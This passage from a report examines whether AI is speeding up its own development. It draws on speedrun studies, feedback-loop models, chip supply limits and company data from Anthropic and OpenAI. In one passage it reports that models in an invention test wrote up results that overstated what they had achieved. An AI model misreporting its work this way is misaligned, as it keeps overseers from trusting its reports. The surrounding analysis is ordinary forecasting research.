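The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, but described the AI work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR concludes that autonomous AI had barely affected progress in NanoGPT so far.

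The small gains fit the apple-picking model, but the evidence for a wall is weaker. METR describes the curves as typically L-shaped, with quick gains and then a plateau. Yet the newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling of the budget adding a roughly similar amount. With one reported run per model and total gains of about 1%, it is hard to tell a wall from slow, continued improvement. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted many of them. It doubts, however, that a cheaper setup would raise the maximum speed-up much. Record 78 already included some AI-made improvements, which under the apple-picking model leaves less for the next AI to find.

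Newer models get much further. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 study by Prime Intellect, which trains models and builds tools for them, covers 153 runs by 18 models on another track of the contest. Contestants on that track may change only the optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments) and related settings, and they try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. The models had no internet access and started at 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of that gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, Opus 5 closed 54% and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%.

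Cunningham and Shetty would expect each generation to reach higher. But Fable 5 had closed only about 41% of the gap after a day and doubled that over the following week, so its limit, if it had one, was far off. Prime Intellect also found that almost all the models hit on the same winning ideas, and that the best ones tested more carefully and returned to ideas that had failed under earlier conditions. The models therefore didn't differ mainly in which ideas they could reach, and assigning each one a fixed height leaves out the skill with which it tested and revisited ideas.

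The models were also catching up with a record that people had already set, and none of them found a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI agents did beat the human record of 2,990 steps, over two weeks and about 10,000 training runs, and the better one reached 2,930. They tuned and combined known methods, and they needed new human records to keep improving. When every idea had to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

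How much this matters depends on how much progress comes from ideas that are easy to find. In an earlier study of the main speedrun, METR (2026) sorted 77 records by how obvious their ideas were. Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for a 21-fold speed-up out of 31-fold in total, and deep ideas for the remaining factor of about 1.5. An AI that never had a deep idea might therefore still produce most of the speed-up. But many of the shallow records imported techniques from research elsewhere, so someone else had already done the harder work of developing them. The four records credited partly to AI were all shallow or moderate, though METR notes that recent human records look much the same and that four are too few for a comparison.

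### Narrow and broad capability

An acceleration can also continue inside the laboratory while AI's abilities elsewhere improve slowly. The feedback loop depends on AI being good at improving algorithms, and it may not have to be good at running a hospital or judging a legal dispute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which contributes to algorithmic research, from broad capability, which affects economic output. They admit that the division is too clean. An acceleration in easily checked work would probably include much of mathematics and programming, and its economic effects would be real but very uneven.

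For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms have to keep improving it. The passthrough is now the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency A rises by 1%. Let κ be the percentage change in that passthrough for each 1% rise in A. If AI does all the research on fixed chips, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λ−β), and that of broad capability to A^(λ−β+κ). Broad capability therefore accelerates if

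λ − β + κ > 0

For broad capability to accelerate, the feedback must outweigh both the growing difficulty of research and any fall in the passthrough, which is how much algorithmic improvements help with other work. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the passthrough can fall by at most 7% each time efficiency doubles. If it falls by 20% per doubling instead, then after a tenfold rise in efficiency, algorithms are improving 26% faster than at the start, but broad capability is improving 40% more slowly.

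Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that κ is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation. This is only moderately reassuring, because work that is hard to score rarely becomes a benchmark, so a widening gap between narrow and broad capability might not show up in the index. AI did much worse on METR's tests of judgement than on coding, which suggests that such a gap exists but doesn't show whether it is widening.

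They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, although they roughly estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They also suggest that a narrow acceleration might soon become broad, because an AI that only pursues better benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm could quickly make AI better at messy work where data is scarce.

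That would take an invention, and current models are much better at optimising than at inventing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. If a later model does invent such a method, broad capability could jump after a long period of slow progress, because the laboratory's other algorithms would have been improving rapidly all along.

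## Feedback through chips and investment

A software intelligence explosion, by definition, happens on a fixed stock of chips, but AI companies keep buying more. AI could add to the supply by designing better chips, helping factories make more of them, and earning the money to pay for them.

New chips speed up software research even if AI had no part in making them. Let Z be the computing power that runs AI researchers. If AI does all the research, research effort is proportional to A·Z, and the growth rate of efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β) · Z^λ. If the returns to research r are exactly 1, A drops out, and with λ = 0.6 each doubling of computing power makes efficiency grow 1.5 times as fast. If r is below 1, efficiency eventually grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as computing power, because at that rate the new chips just offset the growing difficulty of research. For the chess program's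 r of 0.83, that is about five times as fast. New chips can therefore greatly speed up progress even when the software loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, but progress slows again if the supply of chips stops growing. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if AI makes that supply grow faster.

### Why output can buy machines but not researchers

When people do the research, better technology raises output but hardly raises the number of researchers. A country that doubles its income can pay its scientists more and attract some people from other jobs, but its population doesn't double, and a new researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Chips that run AI researchers can be manufactured like other products, so once AI can do research tasks, higher output pays for more research labour, which improves technology and raises output again. Davidson and colleagues call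 this the economic feedback loop and distinguish it from the technological loop between fields of research.

The economic loop can also run inside one company. Cunningham and colleagues point out that output in their model can mean either GDP or a single AI firm's revenue, and that the loop is clearly already operating in the second case. OpenAI (2026) calls it a "flywheel", in which better infrastructure leads to better models, better models lead to better products and more revenue, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure.

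Suppose that 1% more capability brings in y% more revenue, and 1% more training compute raises capability by c%. One trip round the loop then turns a 1% gain in capability into a gain of y·c%. If y·c is above 1, capability accelerates even without better algorithms. If it is lower, the loop still adds to the feedback through research. This calculation assumes that the stock of computing grows in proportion to revenue, but AI companies don't currently work that way. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, outside investors pay for most of their spending. Investors can therefore keep the loop running before the revenue arrives, or stop it by losing confidence.

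### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues combine the technological and economic loops in one condition. A simplified version divides the economy into software research, hardware research, research on general technology, and the production of goods. Let α_S, α_H, α_G and α_Y be the shares of these four kinds of work that AI has automated, and let r_S, r_H and r_G be the returns to the three kinds of research. Growth becomes explosive if

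α_S·r_S + α_H·r_H + α_G·r_G + α_Y > 1

The amount of AI labour depends on the product of three things: the efficiency of algorithms, the computation that a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on chips. If AI labour rises by 1% and σ is 1, effort in software research rises by α_S%, which eventually raises the efficiency of algorithms by α_S·r_S%. Hardware research raises the computation that a dollar buys in the same way. Research on general technology raises output, and spending on chips rises with it if chips get a fixed share of output. The fourth effect is that more machines produce more goods, including more machines. Its term has no r because it needs no research. If the four effects add up to more than 1%, each round adds more AI labour than the one before.

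Davidson and colleagues use returns of about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general technology. In other words, each doubling of cumulative research doubles the computation per dollar five times, but makes the rest of the economy only about 25% more productive. These are the resulting thresholds:

| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum of the weights | Automated share needed |
|---|---|---|
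| Software research only | 1 | about 100% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| All research and production | 7.3 | 13% |

A short calculation confirms the 17% threshold. If AI does 17% of the tasks in software and hardware research, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 0.17% in each. Algorithms become 0.17% more efficient, and a dollar buys 5 × 0.17%, or 0.85%, more computation. Together, these gains add 1.02% to AI labour, slightly more than the original 1%. At 16%, the total would be 0.96% and the loop would die out. In the last row, the simplified condition gives 13.7% rather than 13%, partly because it leaves out ordinary machines and buildings, which also grow with output. Including them, with a one-third share of production, lowers the threshold to 13.4%.

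The thresholds are low almost entirely because of the value of 5 for returns to hardware research. Forethought also starts from 5 but lowers it to 3, assuming that human thinking makes up only 60% of what goes into hardware research. It then raises the value to 6 because better chips also let a laboratory train more capable models, and lowers it to 4 because the easy ideas will run out. Forethought makes a further reduction, which it doesn't quantify, because some experts think the current kind of chip is close to its physical limits. To set off an explosion through hardware alone, AI would have to automate a third of hardware research if returns were 3, or half if they were 2.

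### What the six-year simulation assumes

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. The condition holds comfortably here, since 1 + 0.05 × 6.32 is about 1.32.

Automating that 5% makes the result much less dependent on r_S, the disputed returns to software research, because it lowers the required value from above 1 to 0.68. Even the estimate from the chess program meets that requirement. If r_S were only 0.5, AI would have to automate about 8% of the other work.

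But automating 5% has this effect only because the simulation sets σ to 1, which lets AI labour on a few tasks keep adding to research effort without limit. At σ = 0.5, AI that does 5% of hardware research can never raise total effort in that field by more than 11%, even if people move to the remaining tasks. Automating 20%, enough for an explosion at σ = 1, would raise effort by at most 56%. An explosion would then require automation to keep spreading quickly. Davidson and colleagues allow for this elsewhere in the paper, but it is a much stronger assumption than 5% automation.

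The simulation also treats automation as a one-time shock, after which the automated shares stay fixed. This probably makes progress too abrupt at the beginning and too slow in later years, since an AI that improved by several orders of magnitude would be very unlikely to still automate only 5% of hardware research.

Another assumption is that the economy starts from balanced growth, with every sector growing at a steady rate that its inputs can sustain. That poorly describes the present, because spending on AI chips is growing many times faster than the economy. If some of today's progress comes from a build-up that can't last, the simulation starts too fast and the six years are too short.

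### From a better design to working chips

AI is already helping to design the chips it runs on. OpenAI developed its first chip, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom. The chip went from initial design to tape-out (when the design goes to the factory) in nine months, and OpenAI says its own models sped up parts of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) put the time at about 16 months, counting from when OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says designing such a chip from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years. It adds that Broadcom reuses much of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much time AI saved.

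Even a chip that is designed very quickly takes a long time to reach data centres. OpenAI expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and greater capacity in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). The project therefore takes at least two and a half years to reach large-scale use, including 16 months of design. If AI had done the design instantly, the other 14 months would still have limited the speedup to about twofold. OpenAI is developing the second generation while it deploys the first, so new chips can arrive more often than every two and a half years, but an improvement in AI still takes that whole period to produce more computing power.

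Jalapeño also isn't meant for training. It can run more AI researchers, but a laboratory short of compute for experiments would benefit only indirectly, by moving AI researchers to the new chips and running experiments on the chips this frees.

AI agents can now take on more of the design work. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports on a processor called Frostbite, which achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a core that executes its instructions strictly in order. On the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned, the figure was 3.83 times. These results come from tests before manufacture, against a simple kind of core. They suggest that AI can produce new designs, but are little evidence of whether it can beat the best AI chips, on which large teams have worked for years.

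### Factories, power and money

Better designs improve each chip, while the production loop requires more chips, and therefore more factories, data centres and power plants. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a company has to wait as its investment in computing grows:

| Main constraint | Company's investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
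| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. Investors don't want to bet hundreds of billions of dollars at once, so they wait to see how one expansion pays off before funding the next. Longer lead times make them wait longer. Epoch AI estimated that this would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* likewise expected the current fivefold yearly scaling to slow within about two years.

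Some projects go much faster. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. In October 2026, the chip manufacturer TSMC announced another factory for its 3-nanometre chips, where it plans to start production in the first half of 2028 (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*). That is less than two years, though a company that already runs such factories has an advantage, and reaching full capacity takes longer. TSMC has reason to hurry, since its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that demand for AI chips had outstripped supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). AI and robots might shorten construction further, but the first robots would have to come from factories that people build at today's pace.

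Opposition can also stop projects. According to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years.

So far, spending has grown fast enough to overcome these obstacles. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, and computing capacity by over 200%. If we treat these as 2.4-fold and threefold growth, a dollar bought only about 25% more capacity each year, and higher spending accounted for four fifths of the growth in capacity on a logarithmic scale.

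Spending can't keep growing like that for long. If it starts at 1% of GDP and the economy grows by 5% a year in money terms, it reaches 10% of GDP in under three years and exceeds GDP in less than six. Cunningham and colleagues call this limit running out of GDP. AI could delay this by making the economy grow much faster, but there is little sign of that yet. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

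### An acceleration over years

Forethought nevertheless considers the slower loops more likely to sustain acceleration than the software loop:

| Loops at work | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

The argument for chip production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chips, which already gives returns of 1. Any improvement in robots then pushes the returns above 1, unless the difficulty of extracting raw materials grows faster than technology improves. To combine feedback loops, Forethought adds up their returns, which resembles the condition above for the case where every task is automated.

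These are rough judgements that set aside regulation and other human obstacles. Forethought also expects the returns to be correlated, since all the loops would be weak if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research. Its estimate of a 75% chance that at least one of the first two loops could sustain acceleration reflects this correlation. If the two loops were independent, the chance would be 82.5%.

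Acceleration can be likely and still be slow. By Burtsev's rule, an extra gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. Suppose that number is 3 for chip technology, in line with Forethought's lower figure, and that a cycle takes two and a half years, as for Jalapeño. The gain then needs at least 19 months to double, compared with just under four months for a software loop with the same reproduction number and a six-month cycle. If chip production has a reproduction number of 1.2 and depends on new factories that take four and a half years, the minimum doubling time is 17 years. Robots that build factories in months would greatly shorten this time.

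The loops through chips and investment can keep progress accelerating where software alone would slow down, but over years rather than months. In the meantime, the pace of software progress depends heavily on how fast the ordinary supply of chips grows. Suppose AI does all the software research, with r at 0.83. If computing capacity kept growing threefold a year, algorithmic efficiency would head towards growth of more than 200-fold a year. If spending on chips instead grew only as fast as the economy, and a dollar still bought 25% more capacity each year, capacity would grow about 1.3-fold a year and efficiency would head towards growth of less than fourfold a year, not much faster than today. A takeoff that begins before the spending boom ends could therefore be far more abrupt than one that begins a few years later, even if the AI systems were equally good at research.

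## How strong the feedback is today

Whether a takeoff could begin while the supply of chips is still growing this fast depends on how strongly AI already speeds up its own development. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated this from public data. They divide the feedback loop into three steps: research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each step has an elasticity, and if the product of the three is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

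### The 15% threshold

The elasticity of the first step is the returns to research, r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so r is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. For the second step they use the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index, 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency. There is almost no evidence on the third. Let u be the amount by which the logarithm of research effort rises when AI gains one index point. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is then

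1 × 6.5 × u > 1, or u > 0.154

Each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if the switch had made its research 15% more productive.

To see how far away that is, Cunningham and colleagues look at the past two years. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time found no clear gain in programmers' productivity, and one influential study found that AI slowed them down. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. If that gain took 16 points, then

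u = ln 4/16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. The product of the three elasticities is 6.5 × 0.087, or 0.56. For it to reach 1, the same 16 points would have had to make research about twelve times as productive. The match between gain and score is loose, because the staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

A loop with a strength of 0.56 still speeds up progress. If a larger training run raises capability by one point, the better AI eventually adds another 0.56 points through research, those add 0.31 more, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 points. So if staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, capability eventually grows about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback, and then holds that pace.

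| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point (u) | Strength of the loop | Eventual pace of progress relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 12-fold | 15% | 1 | keeps rising |

The threshold is uncertain because r is uncertain. The highest estimate of algorithmic efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year. If that is right, the same growth in effort implies an r of 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%. A gain of 9% per point would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a gain of 4% would not. The conclusion that the loop is still below the threshold therefore depends on the lower estimates of efficiency growth being right, or on the fourfold figure being too high.

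### Is research four times as productive?

The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In March 2026, 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams estimated their output with Mythos Preview relative to what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because developers are known to overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues call an overestimate very likely. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

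METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put the loop's strength at 0.14 to 0.28. But the two surveys covered different people and different AI systems, and METR's respondents could have overestimated their gains too, so the gap between the surveys doesn't show how much Anthropic's staff exaggerated.

Even correct answers to the survey would measure only what people produce, and research effort also includes experiments. If labour makes up a third of research spending and σ between labour and computing is 1, making labour four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is only 3% per index point. Some of the reported gain also comes from running far more AI rather than from better AI, so the calibration should count only what a more capable model adds on the same inference budget.

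Estimates also differ on how much a given gain in labour productivity speeds up progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an estimate by Anthropic that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the fourfold one observed in a survey, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research finds this far too high if the gain means that researchers work that much faster, and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. If the pace of progress rises as a power of labour productivity, a fourfold gain makes progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood Research's.

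The current value of u could also be higher than 9%, because that figure is an average over 16 points and Cunningham and colleagues think that recent points have added more than earlier ones. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A single survey can't rule out, for example, that research became only 1.2 times as productive over the first eight points and 3.3 times as productive over the last eight. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last eight points would have added 15%, which is right at the threshold.

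### From more code to more research

The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge has risen eightfold, which looks even larger than the survey gains. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

How much more research the extra code produces depends on how much of the work was coding to begin with. According to a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, if coding used to take half of researchers' time and research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, improvements in coding can at most double the amount of code, because the other work would take up all the time saved. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that the proportions are not fixed or that much of the new code is worth less than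 the old.

The many-task formula can put numbers on the first possibility. Let every line of code be as useful as before, and let people move freely from coding to other work:

| Coding's original share of the work | Rise in research labour's output at σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| A quarter | 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold |

The value of σ hardly matters here because the calculation starts from the amount of code, which already reflects how much effort people shifted to coding. With a lower σ, coding has to speed up more to produce the same eightfold rise. Coding's original share matters much more, and the companies could estimate it from old records of how their staff spent their time.

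Some of the new code is probably worth less, because people now do things they would not have bothered with before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes are worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now come up with many more ideas than they can pursue.

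Anthropic nevertheless argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired good research taste, with people spending their time setting directions, which is a few per cent of the work. A large gain is plausible in that case. If people did only 5% of the tasks and σ was 0.5, the ceiling on research effort would be 400 times the human level. Research effort could not grow past that ceiling unless the human share of tasks kept shrinking.

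### What the companies measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how its researchers use coding agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. These are some of the main figures from the two companies:

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Success in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | Whether Claude finished without needing corrections, as judged by another copy of Claude |
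| Anthropic | Code for training a small model made 52 times faster, up from 3 times a year earlier | Optimisation towards a fixed goal; a skilled person reaches 4 times in four to eight hours |
| OpenAI | 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday | How long agents run, whatever they achieve |
| OpenAI | Record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026 | Activity, which a growing supply of computing also raised |
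| OpenAI, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues | 100-fold rise in six months in internal coding inference's share of research computing | How much computing OpenAI assigns to coding agents |

A share can't exceed 100%, so a hundredfold rise means coding agents used at most 1% of OpenAI's research computing at the start of the six months. The rise is strong evidence that OpenAI finds agents more useful than before, but weaker evidence of how useful they are now, since the final share could be anything from a fraction of a per cent to 100%.

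The actual share would be worth knowing, because it offers a second way to estimate u. Cunningham and colleagues treat one index point of capability as equivalent to about 15–30% more AI researchers, a figure they derive from older work on trading training against inference. They also assume that a laboratory spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. In that case

u = (0.15 to 0.3) × inference's share of research spending

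If inference makes up 10% of spending, u is between 1.5% and 3%. To reach 15%, laboratories would have to spend at least half of their research budget on running AI researchers, and at the lower end of the range even the whole budget would not be enough. The threshold therefore looks much further away by this method than it does in the surveys. But the method would miss most of the benefit if agents are worth far more than they cost and a laboratory can't find enough good uses for more of them. The figures on the trade-off between training and inference also predate today's agents.

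Measures of how far AI has taken over research, such as Anthropic's ratings of its 378 task categories, are closer to the inputs the task models use. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development by September 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). If that quarter once took a quarter of the staff's time, and people still did everything else alone, research effort at σ = 0.5 could be at most 1.8 times what the staff would achieve without AI. The real limit is probably higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

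OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, using Epoch AI's proposed list of research tasks. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. People also still had to guide the agents through longer tasks, intervening at least once in over half of the successful ones that would take a person four to eight hours.

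Anthropic tried to measure judgement directly, using 129 real research sessions in which a researcher took a detour. It gave models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% five months later. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20%. With win rates of 64% and 20%, a model would win 42% overall if half of all decisions were detours. The improvement between models is more informative than the 64%, and it suggests that AI is starting to help with work that people still mostly do.

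### When AI does the whole project

If AI could carry out research projects by itself, the human share of the work would matter much less. Anthropic's most favourable example is a project on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

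AI has done worse when it had to invent something. In the October 2026 test that Owen described for Epoch AI, two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

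In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The same weakness may extend to less ambitious work. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

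These failures are good evidence that AI can't yet replace a research team, but the loop doesn't require that. People can choose the method and check the results while AI does the engineering that Kirgis and colleagues' agents could do. In TasteVal, the best model used computing power for experiments more efficiently than experts did, which suggests that AI can also already improve some research decisions when the goal is clear. The strength of the loop depends on what people and AI achieve together, most of which can go unmeasured in tests of AI working alone.

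### Has progress already sped up?

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve instead of studying the individual steps. METR did this in its assessment of Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

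Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR offers two explanations for that gap. The data may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

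In earlier figures, the estimated speedup depends heavily on where the faster period begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses the trends that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview. Growth rises 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the faster period begins at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it begins at the next model, Opus 4.6. But the second estimate covers only about two months, so one unusually good model could account for most of the increase.

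*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Such factors have sped up progress before. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. AI contributed little to research at that time, so a good new method alone can almost double the pace.

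If METR's 1.9 and 80% are both right, AI's help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the calibration, the eventual pace is 1/(1 − strength), so a pace of 1.7 implies a strength of about 0.4, between the values for twofold and fourfold gains in research effort. A threefold speed-up, the top of METR's range, would imply a strength of 0.67 if it were all due to AI. These values are probably too low if the full effect of recent models has yet to arrive, which is quite possible after only a year. AI also gave some help during the baseline period, which hides part of its effect. Still, we would expect the observed speed-up from a loop well short of the threshold, so it doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining.

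Anthropic's safety policy has a different threshold, called dramatic acceleration. Anthropic would meet it if overall progress were twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI were plausibly the cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

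The case was close even before the assessment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic publicly put its acceleration below twofold in August, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whichever side of 2 the true figure is on, Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of progress, and a steady twofold speed-up requires a feedback loop strength of only 0.5.

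What happens next depends more on whether the feedback is getting stronger than on how strong it is today. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is a reason to take further acceleration seriously, but much of the evidence that Anthropic didn't redact concerns tasks with clear answers. Bottlenecks in choosing problems or judging vague results could easily not show up in such data.

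### Measurements that would show a crossing

Most of the missing data already exist inside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could measure and publish without giving away their methods:

| Data | What they would help estimate | What is public now |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation of models released since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Uncertain outside estimates |
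| Yearly spending on staff, experiments and inference for research | Growth in research effort, and with it r | Some totals, but nothing on inference |
| Number of staff by role and seniority | Growth in human research labour | Total headcounts |
| Results of giving researchers models of different capability | The gain per index point, u | Surveys |
| Progress by people, AI and mixed teams on real training problems at different budgets | Which work AI can take over | Benchmarks and public contests |
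| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution to progress | No overall figure |
| Efficiency gains tested at several model sizes | Whether better algorithms raise capability as much as more computation does | A few studies, mostly of small models |

Efficiency figures would narrow the range for r the most. They would also help with Tadepalli's model, although it requires the cost of running AI as well as training it.

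A randomised trial would give the best evidence on u. Comparing models one point apart would be nearly hopeless, because teams differ so much that gains of 9% and 15% are hard to tell apart. With models five points apart, research should become 2.2 times as productive if the loop is at the threshold, and 1.5 times as productive if each point adds 9%. Both groups would need the same budgets for inference and experiments. The trial would also have to run long enough to measure improvements in algorithms, because counting finished tasks would have the same problem as counting code.

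Some of this may become possible soon. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic begins to report how much of its research AI leads and how it divides its computing among different uses. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data, and they could repeat the trial with each new generation of models.

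The trials are worth repeating because the pace of progress alone is a poor warning. A fourfold speed-up would correspond to a feedback strength, u, of 0.75 and a tenfold one to 0.9, so progress could become extremely fast without the loop crossing the threshold. The loop could also cross it and then fall back, as in a growth spurt. Repeated trials would detect a rising u while the pace was still settling, giving a laboratory some notice before the acceleration was obvious.

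## What full models and forecasters predict

Complete models combine several of these mechanisms and trace a path year by year. Most treat tasks as complements, yet their predictions range from a takeoff within months to economic growth that stays close to its present rate for most of this century. The models differ mainly in how fast they let automation spread.

### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

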